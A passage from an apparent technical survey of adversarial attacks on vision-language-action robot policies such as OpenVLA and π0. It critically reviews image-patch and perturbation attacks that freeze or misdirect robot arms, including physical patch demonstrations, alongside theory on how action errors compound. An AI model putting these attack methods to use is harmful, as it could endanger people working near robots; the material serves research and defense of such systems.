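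The altered images froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π0 in 59.8%. Random noise froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and the other two in none. Images tuned against a single instruction froze the three policies in 17.0%, 20.1% and 2.5% of cases, respectively. Most of the improvement came from tuning against many varied instructions at once, which raised the rates to 93.4%, 70.1% and 49.1%. The search for resistant wordings, a more elaborate part of the method, added 2 points on OpenVLA, 3 on SpatialVLA and 11 on π0, the hardest policy to freeze.

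These are shares of images, not of rollouts. A robot that freezes on one image would plausibly stay frozen, but a person reaching into the scene would change the image. FreezeVLA tests the attack only on simulation benchmarks and names this as a limitation. The attack also alters pixels across the whole image, so an attacker would need access to the camera's data, which a printed sheet of paper does not provide. FreezeVLA does seem right that people could easily mistake a motionless robot for one that is on standby or has finished its task, and so be slow to step in.

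Li and colleagues also list results for FreezeVLA, but their figures match those in the original paper, so they are not an independent check. They label the third policy π0-FAST, while the original paper has π0. π0-FAST seems more likely to be correct, because the attack targets a token that ends an action sequence and the original π0 has no action tokens.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

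The patches from TMA look like colourful noise, and people may notice them. Han and colleagues designed their attack, DURA, to produce patches that look more natural. They argue that this is harder for a robot than for an image classifier, because an attacker who wants a classifier to output "cat" can work cat-like shapes into the picture, whereas an action such as "stop moving" has no appearance to imitate.

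DURA adds some noise to an ordinary picture, then uses an image generator to remove the noise in small steps. After each step, DURA shifts the result slightly toward making the policy output the target action. It also pulls the result back toward the path the unaltered picture would have taken, which keeps the picture recognisable. As with TMA, the search covers many images at once. On six automatic measures of image quality, scenes with a DURA patch were closer overall to scenes without a patch than scenes with patches from older attacks were. These measures may not match what a person in the room would notice.

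The method uses the policy's gradients when the attacker has white-box access. With only black-box access, it tries many variations of the patch and moves toward those that bring the robot's actions closer to the target. By default, this search uses about 205,000 queries per patch, which would take a single robot more than nine hours at OpenVLA's usual speed of six actions a second. A black-box attacker must therefore be able to send the policy a very large number of images of their own choosing, which someone who merely stands near a robot cannot do.

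On OpenVLA, the black-box version made every rollout fail on the Spatial suite, but only 68% on Goal. With white-box access, every rollout failed on all suites, but attack precision, the share of steps that match the target action, ranged from 61% to 99% across them. Han and colleagues ran each suite's 100 rollouts only once, so smaller differences between suites may be due to chance.

The DURA paper also compares its 100% on OpenVLA with 95.4% for FreezeVLA. The 95.4% matches the figure in the original FreezeVLA paper, where it is the share of images that freeze the policy. DURA's figure is the share of rollouts that fail, so the comparison is not a fair test of which attack is stronger.

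Han and colleagues' test on a real Franka arm is the clearest physical demonstration of a held action among these attacks. The robot's task was to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the researchers placed a printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This repetition makes it unlikely that something other than the patch stopped the arm. They also report making the arm move forward by mistake, which is harder to explain as a general disruption of the robot's control policy. These demonstrations show that the effect is possible on a real arm, but without a success rate they don't show how reliable it is.

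### Whether the action tokenizer explains the differences

TMA, RoboGCG and FreezeVLA all worked best on OpenVLA. TMA and RoboGCG worked worst on π0-FAST, as did FreezeVLA if that is the policy its developers tested. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to the action tokenizer, the part of a policy that converts between movements and tokens. They suggest that a tokenizer that uses simple bins makes a policy easier to attack.

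This explanation is plausible for TMA. Binning represents each component and time step separately, as *ActionPiece* (2026) notes, so an attacker who wants to fix only the x-axis can target one token. FAST's compressed tokens do not allow this. The explanation is less plausible for freezing the whole arm, because a second without movement is about the simplest sequence FAST can encode and should produce much the same few tokens each time.

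The type of tokenizer cannot explain why RoboGCG froze SpatialVLA in only 6.92% of trials but OpenVLA in 79.05%, because Li and colleagues class both as policies that use bins. SpatialVLA fits its bins to the data and adds information about three-dimensional position. It also predicts chunks of actions, as π0-FAST does, while OpenVLA predicts one action at a time. With only three policies to compare, any of these differences could be responsible.

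The way the policies process images might also be a cause. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the features a policy's image encoder produces with and without an adversarial patch. The researchers found strong features like those of a robot at the patch's location, although the attack had been optimised only to change the predicted actions. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that some of their patches resembled the joints of a robot arm. If these patches work by misleading the policy about where its arm is, a policy that also receives the arm's true joint angles, as π0 does, may be harder to mislead, whatever its tokenizer.

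DURA's results are the strongest reason to doubt that FAST protects a policy. On π0-FAST, DURA made every rollout fail with either white-box or black-box access, compared with 14.5% failing without a patch and 20.8% with an ordinary one. The black-box version compares the robot's decoded movements with the target, so it doesn't need to aim for particular tokens. The search method evidently matters too, because Han and colleagues' black-box adaptation of TMA also compares movements but made only 31.3% of rollouts fail.

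Han and colleagues also obtained a failure rate of 58.0% with ordinary white-box TMA on π0-FAST, more than twice the 24.75% that Li and colleagues reported. A low failure rate may therefore reflect how well researchers adapted the attack as much as the policy's resistance. None of these failure rates measures how closely π0-FAST followed the target action. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same data, once with bins and once with FAST, and compare how closely an attack could hold each version to a chosen movement.

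## How an error in one direction of movement spoils a task

An attack on a single component of the action can spoil a whole task. In simulation, most of the single-component attacks that Wang and colleagues tested made nearly every rollout fail. One cause of failure is missing motion, in which the hand never makes a movement the task needs. Another is drift, in which small errors add up because each relative command starts where the last movement ended. The third is coupling, in which a wrong rotation moves the tip of the gripper and sometimes redirects later movements.

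### A 20 cm reach

Suppose the bowl is 20 cm from the gripper along the x-axis, and the policy moves the gripper there in 40 control steps of 5 mm each. The grasp works if the gripper closes within 1 cm of the right place. For simplicity, assume the policy never corrects its course.

If an attacker holds x-axis movement at zero, the hand ends 20 cm short. Giving it more time doesn't help, because it still doesn't move along the x-axis. Sideways and vertical movements can't make up the distance either, since they are at right angles to that axis.

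Drift needs a much smaller error. Because relative commands add up, the hand's position error after N steps is the sum of the errors δ at each step:

e(N) = δ(1) + δ(2) + … + δ(N)

A sideways bias of 1 mm per step uses up the 1 cm tolerance after 10 steps and reaches 4 cm after 40. If the policy gave absolute positions instead, the errors would not add up, and the hand would end only 1 mm off. If each step were 1 mm off to the left or right at random, the errors would mostly cancel and typically leave the hand about 6 mm (√40 mm) from its path, which is within the tolerance. An attacker who only wants the grasp to miss doesn't need to control the exact total, but one who wants the gripper to close 4 cm to the side has to know how many steps the reach will take.

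According to *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest command in LIBERO is a 5 cm movement, but at 20 steps a second the arm completes only about 17% of a requested movement in one step. To add 1 mm of real movement in a step, an attacker must therefore change the request by about 6 mm, or roughly 15 of OpenVLA's bins. A constant error of one bin would move the hand less than 3 mm over the whole reach, which helps explain why shifting to the neighbouring bin has so little effect, even at every step.

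*SILENT DRIFT* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to an action chunk, where a drift of 1 mm per step adds up to 5 cm over 50 steps without a new image. π0 replans after 16 or 25 actions, so it would drift only 1.6 or 2.5 cm before replanning.

An error in rotation also causes an error in position, which grows with distance from the pivot. If the hand turns 5 degrees too far, the end of a spatula 30 cm from the pivot is displaced by 2.6 cm, but fingertips 10 cm from the pivot are displaced by only 0.9 cm. The same error could therefore spoil a task with a long tool and leave an ordinary grasp intact.

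The rotation can also redirect later movements if the commands are in the tool's frame, meaning that "forward" is wherever the gripper points. A 5-degree error at the start of the reach would then bring the hand to a point 1.7 cm from the bowl. If the rotation itself drifts, the position error grows with the square of the number of steps:

e(N) ≈ ½ v ω N²

Here v is the distance the hand covers per step and ω is the rotation error in radians that each step adds. An error of an eighth of a degree per step would leave the hand about 0.9 cm off course after 40 steps, but 3.5 cm after 80.

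The policy in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) instead gives translations in a fixed world frame, so a wrong rotation can still move the tip of the gripper but does not change the direction of later translations. *DyQ-VLA* (2026), which studies policies that run on lower-precision numbers, offers some evidence that rotation errors build up more than translation errors in practice. In that study, translation errors stayed around stable centres over successive queries to the policy, while rotation errors shifted progressively toward larger values.

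### When only the commands are wrong

Cui and colleagues tested drift and coupling without an attacker. They changed how a simulated arm carried out its commands but left the camera images unchanged, so any harm had to come from the movements. In one test, they rotated every movement command by 2 to 25 degrees about the vertical axis, as a badly calibrated camera might on a real robot. In another, they made every movement command 5% to 50% too strong or too weak.

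Without correction, the largest faults in the two tests would cause errors of similar size. A 20 cm reach would end 8.7 cm from the bowl if the commands were turned by 25 degrees, and 10 cm short if they were half as strong as they should be. But turning the commands reduced success much more. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that predicts chunks of continuous actions, normally completed 96.6% of rollouts. Averaged over all five levels of each fault, its success rate was 91.0% with commands of the wrong strength and 67.3% with turned commands. At 25 degrees, average success across eight policies fell from 93.2% to 27.9%. Cui and colleagues showed that the tasks were still possible by replaying human demonstrations with the opposite rotation added, which succeeded about as often as usual.

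Cui and colleagues suggest that commands that are too weak or too strong do little harm because each relative command starts from the pose the policy has just observed. An arm that moves too weakly still heads for the bowl and has less distance left to cover at each new observation. However, a policy that re-aimed perfectly after every movement would also reach the bowl if its commands were turned by 25 degrees, though along a curved path. The policies therefore seem to be worse at correcting direction than distance.

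Large errors of strength can also do great harm. When Cui and colleagues ran the control loop at five steps a second instead of 20, the arm completed about 64% of each requested movement rather than 17%. Average success was only 15.3%, though the policies also received new images less often.

X-VLA, a policy that outputs absolute poses, completed 96.8% of rollouts with turned commands and 97.6% without them. Absolute poses could explain why the difference is so small, since the destination stays in the same place even when the hand has strayed. But Cui and colleagues caution that X-VLA also differs from the other policies in its training data and chunk length, so absolute poses may not be the only reason.

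### Failure rates for each component

Wang and colleagues made patches that held each component of OpenVLA's action at zero. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that failed. The last column is the average for patches optimised on real recordings, and the other columns are for patches from simulation.

| Component at zero | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Average, patches from real recordings |
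|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no patch) | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| None (random-noise patch) | 28.8 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Movement along x | 100 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 68.7 |
| Movement along y | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 84.2 |
| Movement along z | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 51.0 |
| Rotation about x | 94.0 | 37.4 | 51.2 | 87.6 | 67.6 | 58.6 |
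| Rotation about y | 100 | 92.6 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 68.8 |
| Rotation about z | 100 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 100 | 93.2 | 51.2 |
| Gripper | 99.2 | 86.6 | 67.2 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 88.6 |

The results for the three translations fit the idea of missing motion, at least for patches from simulation. A hand that can't move along one axis will rarely reach an object and then carry it somewhere else.

The failure rates in this table do not cleanly rank which directions matter most, however, because they depend both on how much the task needs a component and on how well the patch controls it. When patches from real recordings targeted vertical movement (the z-axis), only 30.2% of rollouts on the Object suite failed. The tasks in that suite are to pick up an object and put it in a basket, which the robot cannot do without moving its hand up or down. The patch must therefore have failed to hold the vertical component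 at zero in the roughly 70% of rollouts that succeeded.

### Are some axes redundant?

In simulation, rotation about the x-axis had the lowest average failure rate, 67.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rotation being a redundant degree of freedom, one that many tasks can do without. In one rollout they show, the robot still puts a bowl on a plate while a patch targets this rotation. They describe all three rotations as redundant for that task because it requires no change in the gripper's orientation.

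The paper's results fit this idea poorly, though it is reasonable. If a task needs no rotation, holding a rotation at zero should do no harm. Yet in the Spatial suite, which includes the bowl task, the attack on rotation about the x-axis made 94.0% of rollouts fail, and the attacks on the other two rotations made all of them fail. Failure rates varied between tasks, so the bowl task may have been easier than the rest, but the successful rollout in the paper was still an exception within its suite.

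The policy may in fact use the rotations, making small turns to keep the gripper upright as the arm moves. Without them, the gripper's orientation could drift. Alternatively, the patches may also disturb components they do not target. This second explanation is an inference, but it seems the more likely one for failure rates above 90%. The attack's objective includes only the chosen component, so the optimisation does not limit changes to the other six. A patch that forces the intended value for one rotation could also send the hand in the wrong direction.

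Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *ExecGap*. They reran three patch attacks from Wang and colleagues on OpenVLA and recorded how far the hand actually moved. On the Spatial suite, it normally moved about 8.5 mm per step, but only 2.6 mm under TMA, 2.5 mm under the distance-based attack and 2.2 mm under the attack that only makes the correct bin less likely. If each attack changed only what it targeted, attacks with such different objectives would be unlikely to slow the hand by similar amounts. However, the hand may also have slowed because the attacks drove the arm to the limit of its reach, where it would stop moving.

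Some tasks probably don't require every component of the action. The attack on the gripper had its lowest failure rate, 67.2%, on the Goal suite, which includes tasks such as turning on a stove that a robot may be able to do without grasping anything. To measure the need for each component properly, researchers could give the policy a normal image and set one component of the resulting action to zero. Any difference between that failure rate and the rate with a patch would show how much the patch disturbs the other components.

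The table also covers only OpenVLA. When Tang and colleagues ran TMA on OpenVLA-OFT and π0, between 53% and 72% of rollouts still succeeded, depending on the policy and suite. With a random patch, 75% to 95% succeeded.

### Repeated errors and spreading errors

Wang and colleagues also write that errors in one dimension "tend to propagate and magnify over time". This may well be true, but their experiments can't show it, because they kept the patch in view for the whole rollout. In the worked example, the attack sets x-axis movement to zero, which removes 5 mm at each of 40 steps and leaves the hand 20 cm short. The hand's distance from its normal path would grow in the same way even if no early error caused a later one.

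To show that an error spreads, researchers have to cause one, stop interfering and see what the policy does next. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, removed a patch during rollouts on the Long suite and found that 36.2% could still succeed after five chunks under attack, compared with 87.0% after errors of the same size in a constant direction. In *DyQ-VLA*, one rollout recovered from an error, while another failed after the same error at a different step. Errors of equal size in different directions also had different outcomes. The 1 cm tolerance in the worked example is therefore a simplification, because a hand far from the bowl has time to correct an error that would ruin the grasp just before the gripper closes.

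### Displacement without failure

A larger error in the commands does not always mean more failures. *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both command error and failures for π0.5, a successor to π0 that also uses flow matching. The paper compared two attacks that slightly alter the whole camera image. The endpoint attack pushes the finished actions away from the ones the policy would normally choose. The path attack does this and also pushes the policy off course at each small step from noise to action.

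The attacks were otherwise the same and used the same amount of computation. The table gives the displacement (the average size of the change in the commands) and the fall in the success rate in percentage points. The second column gives the most an attack could change any pixel, on a scale with 255 steps from darkest to brightest.

| Task | Pixel limit | Endpoint attack: displacement | Fall in success | Path attack: displacement | Fall in success |
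|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 98 | 1.91 | 98 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.94 | 87 | 1.43 | 91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 17 | 0.48 | 38 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.39 | 22 | 0.63 | 35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.54 | 43 | 0.92 | 47 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.35 | 5 |

With the largest pixel limit, both attacks made almost every rollout of task 1 fail, so the path attack could add few failures even though it changed the commands 36% more. With the smallest limit, both attacks changed the commands on tasks 2 and 3 but caused almost no failures, presumably because the hand stayed within the task's tolerance or the policy corrected its course. Similar displacements also reduced success by very different amounts. A displacement of 0.94 reduced it by 87 points on task 1, while one of 0.92 reduced it by only 47 points on task 3.

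Displacement here is the difference between two sets of commands, not a distance in centimetres. Like NAD, it ignores direction, so errors that alternate between left and right count as much as errors that always go left, although only the second kind add up. Measuring physical displacement would require tracking the hand's position over the whole rollout.

The evidence is also narrow, covering one policy in simulation with eight or nine random seeds per condition and three rollouts per seed. The attacker has white-box access and calculates a new alteration each time the policy replans, which requires control of the live camera feed. The results still show that displacement and failure measure different things.

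### Commands the arm cannot carry out

The hand often does not move in the direction of the command, although the arithmetic so far has mostly relied on it doing so. Tang and colleagues designed ExecGap, an untargeted patch attack, to exploit this mismatch. It steers the policy toward commands that the arm will carry out badly in its current pose.

The attack combines two estimates of which directions are hard for the arm. One comes from the Jacobian J, a matrix that converts the speeds of the joints into the velocity of the hand:

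hand velocity = J × joint velocities

When an arm is stretched out almost straight, for example, its joints have to turn a long way to move the hand slightly further outward. One estimate uses the Jacobian to find such directions for any pose. The other uses the motors' limits to find the directions in which the arm can accelerate least. ExecGap then optimises a patch to align the policy's commands with the directions from both estimates, so it needs white-box access to the policy and a detailed model of the robot.

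This attack and the older ones all reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero or almost zero, so the failure rate can't distinguish them. The angle between the commanded and actual movement distinguishes them better. On the Spatial suite, it averaged 14.8 degrees without a patch, 21.7 with TMA and 33.7 with ExecGap. The difference between the two attacks was much smaller on the Goal suite, with 38.1 degrees for TMA and 39.8 for ExecGap.

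In normal operation, the arm's movement differs from the commanded direction by an average of 14.8 degrees. OpenVLA's usual commands probably already allow for this gap, because it learned from demonstrations in which the arm responded in much the same way. That would explain why the gap does less harm than Cui and colleagues caused by turning commands. Commands forced by an attacker may not allow for the gap, so it makes a particular movement harder to produce, even for an attacker who can control the policy's output exactly.

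Tang and colleagues also report how much the size of each movement differs from its command, but these figures are hard to interpret. Taken literally, they mean that the arm completes only about 2% of each command without a patch, whereas Cui and colleagues give about 17% for a similar simulated arm. The units may not match. Comparisons between attacks are more reliable than the absolute values, and so are the angles, because they do not depend on the scale of the commands.

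A further test compared commands of equal size in different directions, starting from the same arm poses. On the Spatial suite, the average angle was 24.9 degrees for the directions that ExecGap classifies as difficult, 22.7 for the reverse of the human demonstration's direction, and 14.6 for random directions. Momentum may explain much of the effect, since a moving arm takes time to turn round. An attack might therefore achieve nearly as much by reversing the hand's direction of movement.

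Tang and colleagues then put printed patches on the table in front of real robots. They ran 50 trials with the patch and 50 without it for each combination of robot and policy. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 64% to 28% on a Kinova arm and from 74% to 36% on a ROKAE arm. π0's success rate fell from 86% to 48% on the ROKAE arm. The trials did not include an ordinary printed patch for comparison, and they measured only whether the task succeeded. They show that the patch disrupts real robots, but not that it does so because the arm carries out its commands badly.

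## How errors grow or shrink when the policy reacts to its own mistakes

The example of the 40-step reach to the bowl assumed that the policy never corrects its course. Real policies react to new images, which can make an error smaller or larger. Suppose the hand has strayed 5 mm to the left of its usual path. If some demonstrations passed through that position, the policy has probably learned to move right from there, and the error shrinks. If none did, training gave the policy no guidance. It may still move right, but it may also continue as if the hand were in the right place, or move further left to a position even less like the demonstrations.

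### A bound on the distance from the path

The reference path is the path a good controller would follow from the same starting scene. Let d(k) be the robot's distance from that path after k steps. The action error e(k) is the gap between the action the policy takes and the one the good controller would take from the same position.

Two things can separate the robot from the path at the next step. The policy's action may be wrong, which adds at most L·e(k), where L is the most that one unit of action error can move the robot. The robot also starts the step in a different place from the path, so it may end in a different place even if it takes the right action. This contributes at most α·d(k). Here α is the combined sensitivity of the arm and the controller: the most by which one step can multiply the gap between two nearby positions when the good controller acts in both. Adding the two contributions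 gives

d(k+1) ≤ α·d(k) + L·e(k)

If the robot starts on the path, applying this rule N times gives

d(N) ≤ L × [e(N−1) + α·e(N−2) + α²·e(N−3) + … + α^(N−1)·e(0)]

Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a bound of this form for attacks that redirect a robot to another task. In their version, k is the number of times the policy replans, so one step can cover several movements. The table shows the bound after 50 steps with L = 1 and an action error of 1 mm at every step.

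| α | Bound after 50 steps | Part due to the first step's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 cm | 0.006 mm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 1 mm |
| 1.1 | 1.16 m | 10.7 cm |

At α = 0.9, old errors fade and the bound levels off at 1 cm, however long the task lasts. At 1.0, the errors add up, as they did in the reach without corrections. At 1.1, each error keeps growing after it occurs, so the earliest ones contribute most to the total.

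These are upper bounds, so a large value does not show that the error grows. Puthumanaillam and colleagues estimate α by adding two worst cases: how strongly the next state depends on the current one, and how strongly it depends on the controller's reaction. Adding them counts every reaction as making the error worse, even one that corrects it. If a controller moves the hand a fifth of the way back to the path at each step, the error shrinks by 20% per step and the true α is 0.8. With 1 mm of new error per step, the hand never strays more than 5 mm. But the estimate gives α = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which puts the bound after 50 steps at about 45 metres. With relative commands, the hand keeps its old offset unless the policy corrects it, so the first term is 1 and the estimate cannot fall below 1.

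Contact with objects is another difficulty. A finger that is off by 1 mm may knock the bowl over instead of sliding past its rim, so α can be very large around a grasp even if it is below 1 while the hand moves through empty space.

### States missing from the demonstrations

The bound treats the action errors as given, but they depend on which states the robot reaches. Developers usually measure a policy's error on states from the demonstrations, whereas e(k) is its error in the states the robot reaches when the policy controls it. An early error can lead the robot to states unlike those in the training data (distribution shift), where the policy may be much less accurate and make larger errors.

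In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. The reasoning is short. Suppose the policy has a probability ε of choosing a wrong action at each step while it is still on familiar ground. In the worst case, one wrong action takes it somewhere it cannot recover from, and it gets every later step wrong too. In a task of T steps, a mistake at the first step spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

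εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

If ε is 0.1%, a task of 100 steps has at most about 5 spoiled steps on average, and a task of 200 steps has at most about 20. A policy that always recovered within a few steps would do much better, because each mistake would spoil only those few steps and the total would grow only in proportion to the task length T.

The remedy is to train the policy on the states it visits. Ross and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2011, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The developers run the learned policy, ask an expert which action would have been right in each state it reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. After several rounds, the data include the policy's typical mistakes and ways to undo them. The main drawback is that the method demands a lot of the expert, who has to judge the right movement for an arm that the policy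 is controlling.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The quadratic bound counts mistakes, which makes sense for words or chess moves, but a continuous action is almost never exactly right. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give an example in which a learner sees n exact values of an unknown function. It can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, yet the expected share of inputs it gets at least slightly wrong stays at 100%. With ε at 1, the quadratic bound is uninformative because it allows every step to be spoiled. Dividing actions into bins, as OpenVLA does, makes mistakes countable again, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this introduces rounding errors, which can also compound.

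Their main theorem shows that errors can grow exponentially even in conditions that look favourable. The physical system is stable, meaning the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when nobody intervenes and when the expert is in control. The expert always takes the same action in the same state, and similar actions in similar states. The learner has only the expert's demonstrations and doesn't know the system's dynamics. The learned policy has to be "simple": it reacts smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

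Under these conditions, the execution error in some problems is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the best achievable training error, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 after 50 steps and 17,000 after 200. The theorem covers every way of training such a policy from demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, so a better training algorithm would not prevent this growth.

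The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations because the expert never makes an error in one direction. The learner therefore has to guess how to react to such errors. With one choice of constants, a policy that copies the expert's demonstrated behaviour and reacts to these errors with strength a multiplies them at each step by 1.2 + a in one system and by −0.95 + a in the other. The best compromise, a = −0.125, gives factors of 1.075 and −1.075, so a 1 mm error grows to about 3.7 cm in 50 steps in either system.

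Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. As training went on, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error during execution rose. Taking random actions or no action caused larger errors at first but eventually smaller errors than every learned policy, because the system settled by itself. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions from random noise, outperformed ordinary imitation, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Neither method produces a "simple" policy in the theorem's sense, so their success does not contradict the theorem.

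A further theorem shows that if the system is unstable without control, such as a pole balanced on its end, the error in some problems grows at least as fast as 2^H until it reaches a ceiling. This holds for every kind of policy, even one with memory, provided that the state has enough dimensions. Another theorem shows that the bound on the error of ordinary imitation grows only in proportion to H if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, the expert can recover from disturbances, the expert's policy and the learned one are both smooth, and the training error is already small.

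The negative theorems show that a low error on demonstrations cannot by itself guarantee good behaviour in closed loop. They are about worst cases designed to be difficult, so they don't show that a robot arm reaching for a bowl multiplies its errors by 1.05 at each step.

### How chunks and noisy demonstrations help

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, examined two common practices that can keep errors from growing exponentially. The simpler one is action chunking. They prove that if the system is stable without feedback and the robot executes long enough chunks, the error over the whole task is at most a constant multiple of the training error, regardless of the task's length. The necessary chunk length increases only with the logarithm of the system's constants.

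Chunks help because the policy cannot react badly while the robot is executing one. Meanwhile, the system's own stability reduces the deviation. If the deviation shrinks by 20% at each step, 17% is left after eight steps and less than 3% after 16. A policy that predicts 16 actions but replans after the first loses this benefit, because it reacts at every step.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a difficult simulated tool-hanging task. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, even among models trained to predict the same number of actions. Chunks are commonly thought to help when the camera does not show everything the policy needs to know. But these policies received the full state of the scene rather than images, so chunks must also help for other reasons.

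If the system isn't stable by itself, chunking is not enough, and the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues recommend slightly disturbing the demonstrator's actions as the robot executes them, but recording the undisturbed actions as the correct ones. The data then show how the expert returns to the path. Because the disturbances enter through the actions, they push the robot toward the same kinds of states the policy's own small errors would. The guarantee requires smooth dynamics and an expert who can recover from small disturbances.

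Some demonstrations must be recorded without noise, because noise shifts the average path slightly and a policy trained only on noisy demonstrations can keep an error that more data will not remove. Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection. On a simulated running robot, it did about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the poor rollouts of the policies it learns from.

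### When chunks help and when they hurt

Xu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They describe chunking as a vulnerability because a small drift adds up within a chunk, whereas a policy that observes after every action can keep the drift bounded. That last claim depends on the policy correcting errors well, because if its reactions make errors worse, observing more often does more harm.

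The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different errors. The table gives two simplified cases for a reach of 48 control steps with relative commands. In the first, the hand starts 1 mm off course, and the policy increases the error by 10% each time it receives a new observation. In the second, an attacker adds 1 mm of error in the same direction at every step, but the policy halves the existing error each time it receives a new observation.

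| Source of the error | New image every step | New image every 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm at the start, made worse by the policy's reactions | 9.7 cm | 1.3 mm |
| 1 mm added at every step, partly corrected by the policy | 2 mm | 2.8 cm |

Long chunks help in the first case because the policy has only three chances to make the error worse, instead of 48. In the second case, they limit the policy to three chances to correct the error, and 16 mm of drift builds up between observations.

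The theorem on chunking does not rule out the second case. It limits the final error to a multiple of the policy's error on the expert's own states, and an injected bias increases that error directly. Even if 20% of any deviation disappears at each step, a bias of 1 mm per step leaves the hand about 5 mm off course.

The theorem also probably does not cover most VLAs. Zhang and colleagues argue that a robot's low-level controller makes the system stable when the policy commands the hand's position. This seems right for absolute positions, but with relative commands a deviation does not fade by itself. Chunks may still help such policies by limiting bad reactions, but the proof does not strictly apply to them.

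### Errors that an attacker chooses

All these guarantees concern errors left over from training, which are small on familiar states and usually shrink with more data. An attacker can cause much larger errors, limited only by the range of actions the policy can output. The attacker can also push every error in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

If α is above 1, an attacker who only wants the robot to fail may do the most damage by attacking early. If α is below 1, late errors matter more because the policy will have corrected most early ones by the time the gripper closes.

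An attack on the camera image or the instruction can also interfere with the corrections. The policy's next view is accurate after a random slip, but if a patch is still in view, the next action may be wrong as well, so e(k) stays large even if the undisturbed policy would have recovered easily. A low error on clean demonstrations is weak evidence that e(k) will be small in that situation. Noisy demonstrations may not help much either, because they cover the states that small random errors lead to, not necessarily the ones an attacker would choose. This would fit the *Beyond Patch Removal* experiments, in which errors from an attack were harder to undo than equally large errors in a constant direction.

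### Releasing a fault midway

Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, used a mechanical fault instead of an attack to test whether errors spread. They locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue with a fully working arm. The longer the fault lasted, the less often the policy completed the task.

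The fault was gone by then and nobody had tampered with the camera images, so later failures must have come from the state the fault left the scene in and from how the policy reacted to it. Jo and colleagues conclude that the fault had carried the robot too far from the states the policy was trained on. That is probably part of the explanation, but the arm may also have knocked something over, or the faulty steps may have used up time if they counted toward the limit. Asking a person to finish the task by remote control from the same states would show how many were still recoverable.

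They also kept a joint locked for the whole rollout. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 96.6% to an average of 48.4% across the seven joints. With the sixth joint locked, 86.9% of rollouts still succeeded, but none did with the second locked, probably because many tasks are impossible when the arm can hardly move up or down. The average therefore mixes tasks that the policy failed to adapt to with tasks that no policy could have completed.

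Jo and colleagues tried to separate failed adaptation from unreachable positions by increasing a joint's friction instead of locking it, which in principle leaves every position within reach. With 300 times the normal friction, π0.5 succeeded in 55.1% of rollouts on average. However, for six of the seven joints, the success rate was within seven percentage points of the rate with the joint locked. That much friction may have nearly locked the joints, so the test is weaker evidence of failed adaptation than it first appears.

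Correcting each movement separately didn't help. One method was given the identity of the locked joint and used the other joints to bring the hand as close as possible to the commanded pose. It averaged 46.8%, slightly less than the policy alone. A small additional network trained to steer the hand back toward its fault-free path did better, at 55.2%. This fits the idea that staying near familiar states matters more than carrying out each command accurately.

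The experiments also show a limit of training with noise, which may not prepare a policy for other kinds of error. The states the arm reached with a locked joint were clearly different from those it reached with noise added to its actions. RobustVLA, a training method designed for several kinds of disturbance, including disturbed actions, averaged 47.5% with a locked joint, which was no improvement.

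### A patch made from the first part of a rollout

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail may not need to predict which states it will reach. A separate group, Wang and colleagues, tested how little of a rollout an attacker needs to see. Their attacker observed the first 10 to 40 images, along with the robot's actions and positions, and made one patch that stayed in view for the rest of the rollout. The attacker also needed some access to the model's internals. It searched for a patch that would draw the policy's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and turn the hand sharply off its smooth path.

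The table shows the percentage of OpenVLA's rollouts that failed. The step limits ranged from 220 on the Spatial suite to 520 on Long, so 10 images make up at most about 5% of a rollout that runs to its limit.

| Images seen | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4 | 83.2 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 58.7 |
| 20 | 70.4 | 86.4 | 60.2 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| 30 | 73.8 | 90.7 | 72.8 | 86.6 | 81.0 |
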